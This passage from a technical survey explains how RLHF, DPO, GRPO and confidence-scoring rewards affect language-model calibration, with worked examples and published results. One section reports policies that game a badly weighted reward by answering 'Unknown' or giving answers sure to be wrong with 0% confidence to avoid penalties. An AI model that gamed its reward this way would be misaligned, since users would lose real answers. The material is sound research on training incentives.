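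With penalties as weak as those Leng and colleagues used, calibrating the reward model would hardly change the optimal policy for a pair with a 70% preference, but it would matter more for near-ties. If people are evenly split between two answers but the reward model assigns 55% to one of them, a policy that started with a 50% chance of giving that answer should end at 55% when $\beta=1$ and at 98% when $\beta=0.05$. Training usually stops before the policy reaches this optimum, so a released policy will usually fall short of these figures.

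### What tuning beta can cancel

If a reward model multiplies every reward difference by the same factor $c$, raising the penalty from $\beta$ to $c\beta$ gives the same best policy as a calibrated reward model. In the example, the overconfident reward model inflates the difference by a factor of 3.5, from 0.85 to 2.94, and a $\beta$ of 3.5 brings the policy back to 0.78. A developer who tunes $\beta$ by looking at the policy's responses might make this correction without measuring the reward model's calibration. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) suggest in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that $\beta$ can serve as a calibration parameter in this way.

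One value of $\beta$ cannot correct overconfidence that varies between prompts. Suppose the reward model inflates score differences by a factor of 3.5 on mathematics prompts but is calibrated on history prompts, and the two answers are otherwise as before. At $\beta=1$, the policy gives the first answer a probability of 0.97 in mathematics and 0.78 in history. Raising $\beta$ to 3.5 corrects the mathematics probability but lowers the history probability to 0.66, so the policy learns too little from an accurate evaluator. Balashankar and colleagues found that score spreads differ between prompts, which suggests that this problem occurs in practice, although they did not establish how much of the variation is error.

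Another option is to change the penalty. Huang, Zhan and colleagues show in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2025) that the KL penalty is too weak to stop a policy from overfitting to an inaccurate reward model. Because the penalty depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio, a reward lead of about $14\beta$ raises a response's probability from one in a million to one half. They add a chi-squared penalty, which grows with the ratio itself, so the same rise takes a lead of hundreds of thousands of times $\beta$.

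### Algorithms that discard the reward's scale

The exponential solution describes the penalised objective, but not every algorithm optimises it. Standard GRPO computes the advantage of each of the $G$ responses in a group as

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Tripling all the rewards triples both the numerator and the denominator of each advantage, so the advantages stay the same. In a group of two, the better response always gets +1 and the worse one −1, whether their rewards differ by 0.01 or by 10.

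Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, work out where this training would settle, leaving aside the clipping of updates. GRPO's penalty term also behaves differently from the usual KL penalty, and the settled policy satisfies

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{1-\bar A(y)/\beta},$$

where $\bar A(y)$ is the average advantage of response $y$ in groups drawn from that same policy. The table applies both solutions to the worked example at $\beta=1$, and gives the final probability of the first answer.

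| Preference the reward model reports | Penalised objective | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| 70% | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| 95% | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.90 |

With only two possible answers, GRPO's result doesn't depend on how strongly the reward model prefers the first. This protects the policy from inflated reward differences, even when the inflation varies by prompt, but it also removes accurate information that two answers are nearly tied. Vojnovic and Yun note that a widely used training library sets $\beta$ to 0.04 by default. At that value, a 51% preference for the first answer would lead the policy to give it with probability 0.80 under the penalised objective, 0.98 under GRPO with groups of two, and more than 0.999 under GRPO with very large groups.

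When a group has more than two distinct rewards, their relative spacing still affects the advantages. Calculations of this kind can predict real training. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) computed where normalised GRPO should settle when the reward included a bonus for diverse answers. Policies with nine billion parameters ended within 0.01 of the prediction.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean score but doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. Tripling the differences between a reward model's scores therefore triples the advantages. Vojnovic and Yun show that dropping the division and using the ordinary KL penalty restores the exponential solution, and with it the effect of the reward model's overconfidence. A common alternative is to divide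 by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which removes an overall error of scale but keeps differences in scale between prompts.

Liu, Chen and colleagues made the change for another reason. They were training on a verifier's verdicts, where the standard deviation is small if nearly all responses to a question are right or nearly all are wrong. Dividing by it gives those questions extra weight. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the weight is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for a question the policy answers correctly with probability $p$, so a question with 95% right answers gets 2.3 times the weight of one with 50%. But removing the division can make results worse. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026), normalising within each prompt improved mathematics results when many training problems were still unsolved, and made little difference once the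 policy had solved most of them.

### Normalisation can create overconfidence

The division can make a policy overconfident even when the evaluator is faultless. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained policies to state the probability of an uncertain event and rewarded them with the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule, based on the actual outcome.

The first test used a minimal policy that chose among 99 probabilities for simulated questions in 20 categories. Standard GRPO trained the policy to choose the highest available probability whenever the true chance was above one half and the lowest whenever it was below. Its ECE was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. In the second test, Qwen3-4B predicted whether disturbing a gene would have a strong effect on cells in a laboratory experiment. Its ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it,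 while accuracy was almost the same. PPO, which doesn't normalise within groups, was also well calibrated in both tests.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose all the reports in a group are close to $\hat p$ and the true chance is $p$. Raising a report slightly earns about $1/\hat p$ per unit if the event happens and costs $1/(1-\hat p)$ if it does not, so the average push is

$$\frac{p}{\hat p}-\frac{1-p}{1-\hat p},$$

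which is zero when $\hat p=p$. But the spread of rewards within the group is also proportional to $1/\hat p$ when the event happens and to $1/(1-\hat p)$ when it doesn't. Dividing by the spread cancels both factors and leaves a push proportional to $p-(1-p)=2p-1$. This is positive whenever the event is more likely than not, however high the report already is.

Some later systems omit the division for this kind of task. *AlphaBet* (2026) omits it for its forecasting agent and proves that normalising generally shifts the best report away from the true probability.

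### Preference collapse with an exact reward model

Xiao, Li and colleagues argue that RLHF distorts preferences even if the reward model is exact. They want the policy to give each answer as often as people prefer it, at least on questions of opinion. By that standard, the policy in the worked example should end up giving the first answer a probability of 0.70, but the calibrated reward model leads to 0.78 because the starting policy already favored that answer. A $\beta$ of 1.9 would give 0.70. If the starting policy had instead given the first answer 0.4 and the second 0.6, $\beta$ would need to be 0.68, so no single $\beta$ works for every pair.

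The distortion grows with the starting policy's imbalance. If the starting policy gives an answer 99% probability and only 30% of people prefer that answer, the trained policy still gives it 98% when $\beta=1$, so even the majority's preference almost disappears from the policy's answers. Xiao, Li and colleagues call the extreme case, in which minority preferences almost disappear, preference collapse. When they sampled pairs of responses from Llama 2 7B and OPT 1.3B, these models usually gave one response a far higher probability than the other, while the reward models' preferences were more evenly spread.

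They suspect that response length explains much of this imbalance, since a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and falls quickly as the text gets longer. A short and a long response can make the same recommendation yet differ enormously in probability, so the probabilities of exact texts don't show how the policy divides its responses between opinions.

Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's responses are:

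$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)-\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

By the same argument as before, the best policy is now proportional to $e^{r}$, which gives 0.70 in the example. This is the only regulariser with that property, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum.

However, this objective does not favour natural language, and a reward model may give passable scores to a vast number of nonsensical texts. One Llama response just repeated a single word. OPT's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable its text is, was above 2,300, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. The researchers therefore applied the entropy bonus only to responses that were probable enough under the starting model, and kept a KL penalty for the rest.

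To test this version, they compared the policy's relative probabilities for two sampled responses with the reward model's preference between them. The average KL divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama at $\beta=1$, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT at $\beta=0.1$. Across both models and three values of $\beta$, the best threshold for each setting reduced the divergence by 13% to 41%. The policies were still far from matching the reward model. Their responses had lower entropy than after standard RLHF in every setting, so matching the reward model more closely on pairs of responses did not make the policies' answers more varied.

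The test also compares the policy with the reward model, not with people. If 70% of people prefer an answer but the reward model assigns it a 95% chance of being preferred, perfect preference matching produces a policy that chooses it 95% of the time. Preference matching removes the distortions from the starting policy and $\beta$, but keeps all of the reward model's miscalibration. Calibrating the reward model therefore matters more here than in standard RLHF with a weak penalty, where the policy would narrow even with a calibrated reward model.

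### DPO and one-sided labels

DPO has a related problem when all the labels for a pair agree. Define

$$h=\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)},$$

which measures how far training has shifted the policy towards the chosen response. The DPO loss for the pair is the reward-model loss with $\beta h$ as the margin, so again no finite value minimises it. The best policy therefore gives the rejected response a probability of zero, whatever the value of $\beta$. The KL penalty is built into DPO's derivation but imposes no limit here.

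One-sided labels are common even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer one response in a pair, there is a 51% chance that three randomly chosen people will all choose it. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF with a separate reward model is less vulnerable to such labels, because developers regularise the reward model and its score differences stay finite. This imperfect fit to the labels means the KL penalty can still limit how far the policy moves from the reference model.

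Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), gives the shift a finite target:

$$L_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

If a share $p$ of the labels favours one response, the targets average to a shift of $(2p-1)/(2\beta)$ towards it. The shift therefore depends on $p$ itself, which can't exceed 1, whereas DPO and RLHF use the log-odds of $p$, which have no upper limit. The table shows the best policy's probability for the first answer in the worked example, again at $\beta=1$.

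| Share of labels for the first answer | RLHF or DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| 95% | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.71 |

IPO makes overconfident labels much less harmful, but a weak penalty still narrows the policy. At $\beta=0.1$, unanimous labels give the first answer 0.996.

The paper's experiments are small and involve no language model. In one, a policy choosing among three actions was trained on a single comparison of each pair, and the comparisons gave a consistent ranking. DPO converged on always choosing the top action at every penalty strength, while IPO stayed close to the starting policy when the penalty was strong. These tests confirm the mathematics, but they don't show how much IPO would improve a language model's calibration. The averaged labels described earlier would address the same problem by changing the data.

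### When a narrow policy is miscalibrated

A preference share measures how many people prefer an answer, not how likely the answer is to be correct. If people are divided over which of two poems is better, a policy that always writes the same one has lost variety, but its confidence can't be compared with its accuracy because neither poem is the correct answer. On factual questions, narrowing a policy's answers harms its calibration only if its accuracy does not rise as well.

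Suppose the starting policy gives its leading answer 60% probability on each of 100 questions and is right on 60. If training raises that probability to 97% without changing which answer leads, the policy is still right on 60 questions and is now overconfident by 37 points. If training also corrects 37 of the 40 wrong answers, the policy is right on 97 questions and is calibrated. A policy can make such gains while its answers narrow when the reward measures correctness directly. In a small experiment in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the share of a policy's outputs that were valid rose to 99.6% while their variety collapsed.

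The log-odds formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward difference as new evidence. If the starting policy's 60% is a calibrated probability that the first answer is correct, and the evaluator adds independent evidence with odds of 7 to 3 in that answer's favor, then 0.78 is the right confidence. If the policy is meant to reproduce the raters' 70%, 0.78 is too high.

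Actual training rarely meets these conditions. Reward models learn what people prefer, which is only partly evidence of what is true. Developers also often build them from pretrained models similar to the policy, so the two may share mistakes and training may count the same evidence twice. A small $\beta$ exaggerates the evidence further. At $\beta=0.05$, training weights one reward model's score as if 20 independent evaluators had each given it.

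Xiao, Hou and colleagues, whose calibration-aware fine-tuning is described above, use preference collapse to explain overconfidence on multiple-choice questions. They argue that a policy which learns to put nearly all its probability on one response in a preference pair will also put nearly all of it on one of options A to D, whether or not that option is right. Their DPO and RLHF models have high ECE, which fits this explanation, but we can't tell from that alone how much is due to one-sided labels, a weak penalty or earlier fine-tuning.

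The exponential solution may also explain why a single temperature can correct the overconfidence of some of these policies. When $\beta$ is small, the reward difference dominates the log-odds, so dividing the log-odds by a temperature $T$ has nearly the same effect as training with a penalty of $T\beta$. One temperature would therefore correct most of the error if the reward differences were too large by a similar factor on every question, but each kind of question would need its own temperature if the factor varied.

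## Rewards for being right, rewards for stated confidence, and graders that err

A policy can become overconfident even if its evaluator never makes a mistake. A verifier that checks only the answer gives no credit for expressing uncertainty, and policies trained on its verdicts often end up expressing near-certainty in every answer. Scoring the policy's stated confidence along with its answer removes much of this overconfidence. But it also creates a new way for evaluator errors to distort that confidence, because the policy learns to predict the grader's verdicts, including the wrong ones.

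### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Suppose a grader gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Abstaining is therefore never the best response, however unsure the model is. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this is why language models still produce confident falsehoods after post-training.

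They mainly target benchmarks. Developers choose data, algorithms and models partly by benchmark scores, so a benchmark that gives no credit for abstaining favours models that guess. In an earlier version of the paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) found that nine of ten popular benchmarks graded answers only as right or wrong. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong, yet it was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

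The proposed remedy is to penalise errors. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is a chosen confidence threshold. An answer with a chance $p$ of being right then has an expected score of

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above $t$. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 to a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 0.9 to a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues would state the penalty in the question, so that the same model could guess when errors are cheap and abstain when they are costly.

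They also tested a simple way to reduce errors in Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. All four models gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method.

The same arithmetic applies to RLVR whenever the verifier scores "I don't know" as a wrong answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) adds a reward for abstaining to RLVR on mathematics problems. A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

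This argument explains why policies guess, but not why they state high confidence. A grader that scores only the answer would give a guess the same score even if the policy added that it was only 10% confident. If stated confidence still rises under such a grader, the rise must be a side effect of training.

### What training on correct verdicts does to confidence

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. On problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the policy's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. The paper defines confidence as the product of all the token probabilities in a response, but that product would be tiny for a long solution, so the reported values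 are probably averages per token. These values are evidence that the policy's text became more predictable, but not that the policy gave each answer a 98% chance of being right.

Calibration improved on one measure but worsened on another. Across five mathematics sets, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, and the ECE of the token-based confidence fell from 0.311 to 0.248. A second measure, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. This measure cannot exceed ECE under the published formula, so Ma and colleagues probably averaged over the overconfident bins alone. If so, the policy was overconfident on fewer answers but by a larger margin.

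Ma and colleagues start their explanation from a proposition that, without a bonus for variety, the best policy puts all its probability on a single correct response. The proof in their appendix supports only the weaker claim that any mixture of correct responses earns the full reward, with a single response as the extreme case. Certainty is justified when a policy always answers correctly, but they argue that near-certainty learned on the training problems carries over to similar problems, where the policy's answer may be wrong.

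In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) compared RLVR with supervised fine-tuning on three Qwen3 models. They trained on 500 examples from CommonsenseQA and, in separate runs, on 500 from a content-moderation dataset released by OpenAI. They also tested the trained models on a related dataset for each task, and measured confidence as the probability of the token that states the final decision. The table gives accuracy and ECE for the 8-billion-parameter model.

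| Question set | Starting model | Supervised fine-tuning | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 80.5% / 0.168 | 81.3% / 0.060 | 83.8% / 0.148 |
| OpenBookQA (new) | 91.6% / 0.072 | 91.8% / 0.043 | 94.4% / 0.049 |
| OpenAI moderation | 81.8% / 0.173 | 88.1% / 0.039 | 88.8% / 0.107 |
| XSTest (new) | 83.6% / 0.155 | 86.8% / 0.068 | 86.2% / 0.135 |

RLVR lowered ECE on every set, but only because accuracy rose while confidence stayed close to 1. Average confidence, again calculated by adding accuracy to ECE, was 0.97 to 0.99 in the starting model and 0.99 to 1.00 after RLVR.

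The comparison also changes more than the training signal, because the RLVR policies reasoned before deciding, whereas the fine-tuned models gave the decision immediately. As Damani and colleagues noticed with their policy, the reasoning had already determined the answer, so the decision token's probability was close to 1 in almost every response. Reinforcement learning therefore had few better-calibrated responses to reward. When Yaldiz and colleagues changed the training objective to adjust the decision token's probability directly, ECE fell by up to 9 percentage points and accuracy stayed about the same.

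### Scoring the stated confidence

If a grader that ignores confidence leaves a policy overconfident, a natural remedy is to make the reward depend on the confidence the policy states. PPO-M and PPO-C, described above, do this in ways that favour extreme numbers. Damani and colleagues instead combine the verifier's verdict with the Brier score, in a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). If $v$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

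$$R = v-(q-v)^2.$$

A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 20% confidence, a right answer earns 0.36 and a wrong one loses only 0.04. For an answer with a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p-\big[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\big] = p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The second term is zero when the policy states its true chance of being right, $q=p$, so honesty maximizes the expected reward for any answer. That reward is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the policy still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36, compared with 0.09 for one with a 30% chance.

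Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with none, one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer removed. A separate run used 15,000 mathematics problems. They left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a step that can itself make a policy overconfident, as described above. Each cell in the table gives accuracy and the ECE of stated confidence, either on the kind of question used in training or averaged over other question sets.

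| Training | HotpotQA run: familiar | HotpotQA run: other sets | Mathematics run: familiar | Mathematics run: other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% / 0.53 | 53.3% / 0.40 | 56.1% / 0.39 | 47.8% / 0.45 |
| RLVR | 63.0% / 0.37 | 53.9% / 0.46 | 72.9% / 0.26 | 52.5% / 0.49 |
| RLCR | 62.1% / 0.03 | 56.2% / 0.21 | 72.7% / 0.10 | 50.9% / 0.25 |

The RLVR row is some of the best evidence that overconfidence can arise without an erring evaluator. For the mathematics run, the researchers kept only problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost perfectly. Estimated average confidence still rose from about 0.95 to 0.99 on familiar questions, and from about 0.93 to nearly 1 on the other sets. ECE fell on familiar questions, where accuracy improved a lot, and rose elsewhere. The increase in confidence is modest because the starting model's confidence was already very high.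 Part of the increase may come from how confidence was measured, since the starting model wrote its confidence as part of its response, while the RLVR policy gave a number only after the researchers added a sentence asking for one.

RLCR removed most of the calibration error on familiar questions and about half of it elsewhere, with little change in accuracy. It also made stated confidence more informative, with an AUROC of 0.69 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.50 after RLVR. The improvement came mainly from the reward. Asking the RLVR policy to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR policy reached 0.09 even without that analysis.

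RLCR still had a large calibration error on unfamiliar questions, with an ECE of 0.21 on the other sets. A separate model trained to predict whether the RLVR policy's answers were right was only slightly worse, at 0.24, but using it requires running a second large model. When the RLCR policy gave different answers to the same question across several attempts, its average confidences in those answers often added up to more than 100%, although at most one could be right.

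### When a wrong answer pays better than an honest one

The balance between the reward for being right and the reward for stated confidence matters. With the Brier score alone, a policy that has a 60% chance of being right and states 60% confidence loses 0.24 on average. If it instead gives an answer that is sure to be wrong and states 0% confidence, it loses nothing. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards avoid this problem.

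Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. Tan and colleagues prove that a reward encourages both honesty and effort exactly when some function $h(c)$, never positive, satisfies

$$f'(c)=(c-1)\,h(c), \qquad g'(c)=c\,h(c), \qquad f(0)\ge g(0),$$

where the values at zero are limits if necessary. For an answer with a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward changes with $c$ at the rate

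$$p\,f'(c)+(1-p)\,g'(c)=(c-p)\,h(c).$$

This is never negative below $p$ and never positive above it, so stating $p$ is a best choice. An honest policy's expected reward changes with $p$ at the rate $f(p)-g(p)$. Since $f$ never falls and $g$ never rises as confidence increases, this difference is never negative if it starts at zero or above, so a better answer never has a lower expected reward.

RLCR meets these conditions, with $h(c)=-2$ and $f(0)=g(0)=0$. Doubling the weight of the Brier term lowers $f(0)$ to −1 and leaves $g(0)$ at 0. An honest policy then earns $p(2p-1)$, which is negative when $p$ is below one half, so the policy does better by giving up on any question it will probably get wrong. Adding a logarithmic score to the correctness reward with equal weight raises that threshold to about 65%.

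Tan and colleagues found this behaviour in training. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on their version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
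| Brier score only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the doubled Brier score, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as expected from the threshold. Some responses were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. But the same reward caused almost no loss of accuracy on a different mathematics set, so a bad incentive does not always produce the bad behaviour.

Giving up is sometimes appropriate. A policy that gives up when its chance of being correct is below one half follows the rule in Kalai and colleagues' test at $t=0.5$. The problem is that this reward gives the same score to an invented answer with 0% confidence as to "Unknown".

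The two approaches turn out to be closely related. Imagine that a policy takes Kalai and colleagues' test at every threshold from 0 to 1, and answers only where the threshold is below its stated confidence. If $w(t)$ is the weight given to each threshold, its total rewards for right and wrong answers are

$$f(c)=\int_0^c w(t)\,dt, \qquad g(c)=-\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt.$$

With $w(t)=2(1-t)$, these equal $1-(1-c)^2$ and $-c^2$, the RLCR reward. Tan and colleagues show that every reward meeting their conditions has this form, apart from constants added to $f$ and $g$.

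The choice of weights affects how a policy errs, because strictly proper rewards differ in how heavily they penalize stated confidence that misses the true chance of being right. The Brier score penalizes confidence that is 20 points too high as much as confidence that is 20 points too low. Other rewards penalize overconfidence and underconfidence unequally. Tan and colleagues arranged eight rewards on a spectrum from those that favor overconfidence to those that favor underconfidence, with the correctness-only reward at the overconfident end, and trained three small models on them. The policies' biases generally followed the predicted order, and correctness-only training produced the most overconfidence. One model departed from the pattern on one mathematics set, where many of its responses had an invalid format. A developer who fears overconfidence more than underconfidence could therefore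 choose a reward that penalizes overconfidence more heavily.

### Whether calibration costs accuracy

Ma and colleagues found that RLCR could lower accuracy, although in theory it favours the same answers as a correctness-only reward. On the 2024 AIME problems, Qwen3-8B scored 40.0% with correctness-only training and 32.8% with RLCR. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the figures were 32.0% and 26.7%.

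The average gap across the five mathematics sets was smaller. RLCR reached 56.5%, while the correctness-only policy reached 60.4% with an ordinary prompt and 57.4% when the prompt also asked for a confidence. Most of the gap therefore disappears when both policies must state their confidence. Each AIME exam year also has only 30 problems, so its results are noisy. Tan and colleagues found that the RLCR reward lowered accuracy by at most about two percentage points across their mathematics sets, and Damani and colleagues found a loss of less than one point on familiar questions. RLCR seems to reduce accuracy slightly in most settings and more in a few.

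Ma and colleagues attribute the cost to a conflict between the gradient for accuracy and the gradient for calibration. Suppose a policy is overconfident, but its more confident responses are also more often right. Making those responses less likely lowers its average confidence and its accuracy together. Let $c$ be the policy's average confidence, $a$ its accuracy, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ its average confidence on right and wrong responses. With a squared loss, their measure of agreement between the two directions is

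$$-2(c-a)\,a(1-a)\,(m_1-m_0),$$

which is negative for such a policy. But their proof treats accuracy as a fixed target for confidence to match, and raising accuracy also closes the gap. Once one includes that effect, under the same assumptions otherwise, the expression becomes

$$2(c-a)\,a(1-a)\,\big[1-(m_1-m_0)\big],$$

which is never negative for an overconfident policy. The proposition therefore does not show that accuracy and calibration must conflict, and the measured losses may have other causes.

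The training algorithm is one possible cause. Ma and colleagues report that RLCR drove stated confidence towards extreme values, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation has the same effect when the reward is a proper scoring rule. Damani and colleagues removed that division for RLCR, but Ma and colleagues keep it in the formula for their own method.

Their remedy, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), rewards the reasoning and answer only for correctness, and the confidence number only for being close to a target. The target is halfway between the answer's correctness and the share of right answers among the eight responses in its group. Training applies each reward only to the tokens it concerns, so a poor confidence number cannot make a good solution less likely.

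DCPO reached an average accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128 on the five mathematics sets. It did better than RLCR on both measures, though only slightly on ECE, where RLCR scored 0.139. Without the separation of rewards, DCPO's accuracy fell to 57.3% and its ECE rose to 0.258, so separating them seems to help in practice, whatever the reason.

The confidence reward subtracts the absolute distance from the target, which is not a proper scoring rule, as Tan and colleagues point out. Suppose a policy answers a question correctly in 60% of attempts and cannot tell which attempts are right. The target is then about 0.8 after a right answer and 0.3 after a wrong one. The average penalty is 0.24 for stating 0.6 and 0.20 for stating 0.8, so the reward favours overconfidence. If the policy were right in 40% of attempts, the best report would be 0.2. One could keep DCPO's separation and replace the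 absolute distance with the Brier score.

### Imitating hedges and learning when to hedge

A policy trained on written demonstrations learns to hedge as often as the people who wrote them, even though its knowledge differs from theirs. Suppose experts answer 95% of the questions in a dataset and say "I don't know" to the other 5%. A model that knows only 60% of the answers, and can't tell which questions the experts couldn't answer, will imitate them by answering 95% of the time. Many of its answers will be guesses, written as confidently as if by an expert who knew the facts. If the model knows more than the demonstrators, it learns to hedge on questions it could have answered.

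Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the reward depends on whether the policy's own answer is right. If the reward also gives credit for well-placed doubt, a policy that is overconfident about chemistry loses reward on chemistry questions, whatever a human expert would have said. Correctness-only RLVR gives no such credit, and it produces overconfidence even though it grades the policy's own answers.

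In the comparison by Yaldiz and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning gave much better calibration than RLVR. This seems to point the other way, but their fine-tuned models learned correct labels under a proper scoring rule and did not imitate anyone's expressions of doubt. Calibration depends on whether the training signal reflects the model's own chance of being right, and in supervised training it can, if the examples reflect that chance.

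Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, use such examples to fix a weakness of reinforcement learning. A policy can learn only from confidence numbers that it actually tries. The three models they examined stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. If a policy states the number $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the push on that number is

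$$\pi_i\,(u_i-\bar u),$$

where $u_i$ is its expected reward and $\bar u$ is the average over all the numbers the policy might state. A number that the policy states 1% of the time gets at most a hundredth of the push it would otherwise receive, however good it would be.

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. The policy had shifted its confidence among a few high values without learning which answers were less likely to be correct. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics set than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. But Ma and colleagues found that RLCR raised the same model's average AUROC from 0.61 to 0.75, so the failure is not inevitable.

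Wang and colleagues add supervised fine-tuning on the model's own responses before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and replace the stated confidence in each with the average of that response's correctness and the question's success rate. They then balance the data so that every confidence level appears equally often, and train the model to imitate the reasoning only in the correct responses. Across 16 benchmarks and five reinforcement learning methods, the added fine-tuning improved calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers, while accuracy stayed similar. Imitation can therefore get a policy to state low confidence, so that reinforcement learning can teach it when to do so.

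### What a policy learns from a grader that errs

All these methods assume that the verdict is correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports how often verdicts are wrong. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one AI verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A rule-based checker on the same set accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of right ones. Such programs usually reject right answers because they do not recognise an unusual format.

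Let FPR be the grader's false-positive rate, and FNR its false-negative rate, the share of right responses that it rejects. Suppose these rates are the same for every response. The grader then accepts an answer with a chance $p$ of being right with probability

$$a(p)=p\,(1-\mathrm{FNR})+(1-p)\,\mathrm{FPR}=\mathrm{FPR}+(1-\mathrm{FPR}-\mathrm{FNR})\,p.$$

The policy never sees the truth, only the verdict. Damani and colleagues' proof applies to any signal that is either 1 or 0, so we can replace correctness with acceptance. The expected RLCR reward becomes

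$$a(p)^2-\big(q-a(p)\big)^2,$$

and the best confidence to state is $a(p)$, the chance that the grader will accept the answer. The same holds for any strictly proper scoring rule. The rule makes the policy honest about the verdict, and so the policy reproduces the grader's errors in its stated confidence.

The table shows the confidence a policy would learn to state under each grader. The third grader is AceMath-7B-RM, a mathematics reward model that accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones in another of the surveyed studies.

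| True chance of being right | AI verifier | Rule-based checker | AceMath-7B-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.55 |

The AI verifier makes the policy overconfident when its true chance of being right is below $\mathrm{FPR}/(\mathrm{FPR}+\mathrm{FNR})$, which is 0.67 here, and underconfident when it is above. The policy would never state less than 34% confidence, even for an answer that is certainly wrong, or more than 84%, even for one that is certainly right. The rule-based checker would make the policy underconfident at every true chance, and the reward model would do so for all but the answers least likely to be right. An erring grader therefore produces overconfidence mainly when it accepts wrong answers and the questions are hard enough that the policy often gives them.

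A developer could easily miss this error. If the same verifier grades the final test, the policy's stated confidence will match the verifier's acceptance rate, and its ECE will be close to zero. The error shows up only when the policy is tested against more reliable labels. More training does not help, since it only brings the policy closer to the wrong target.

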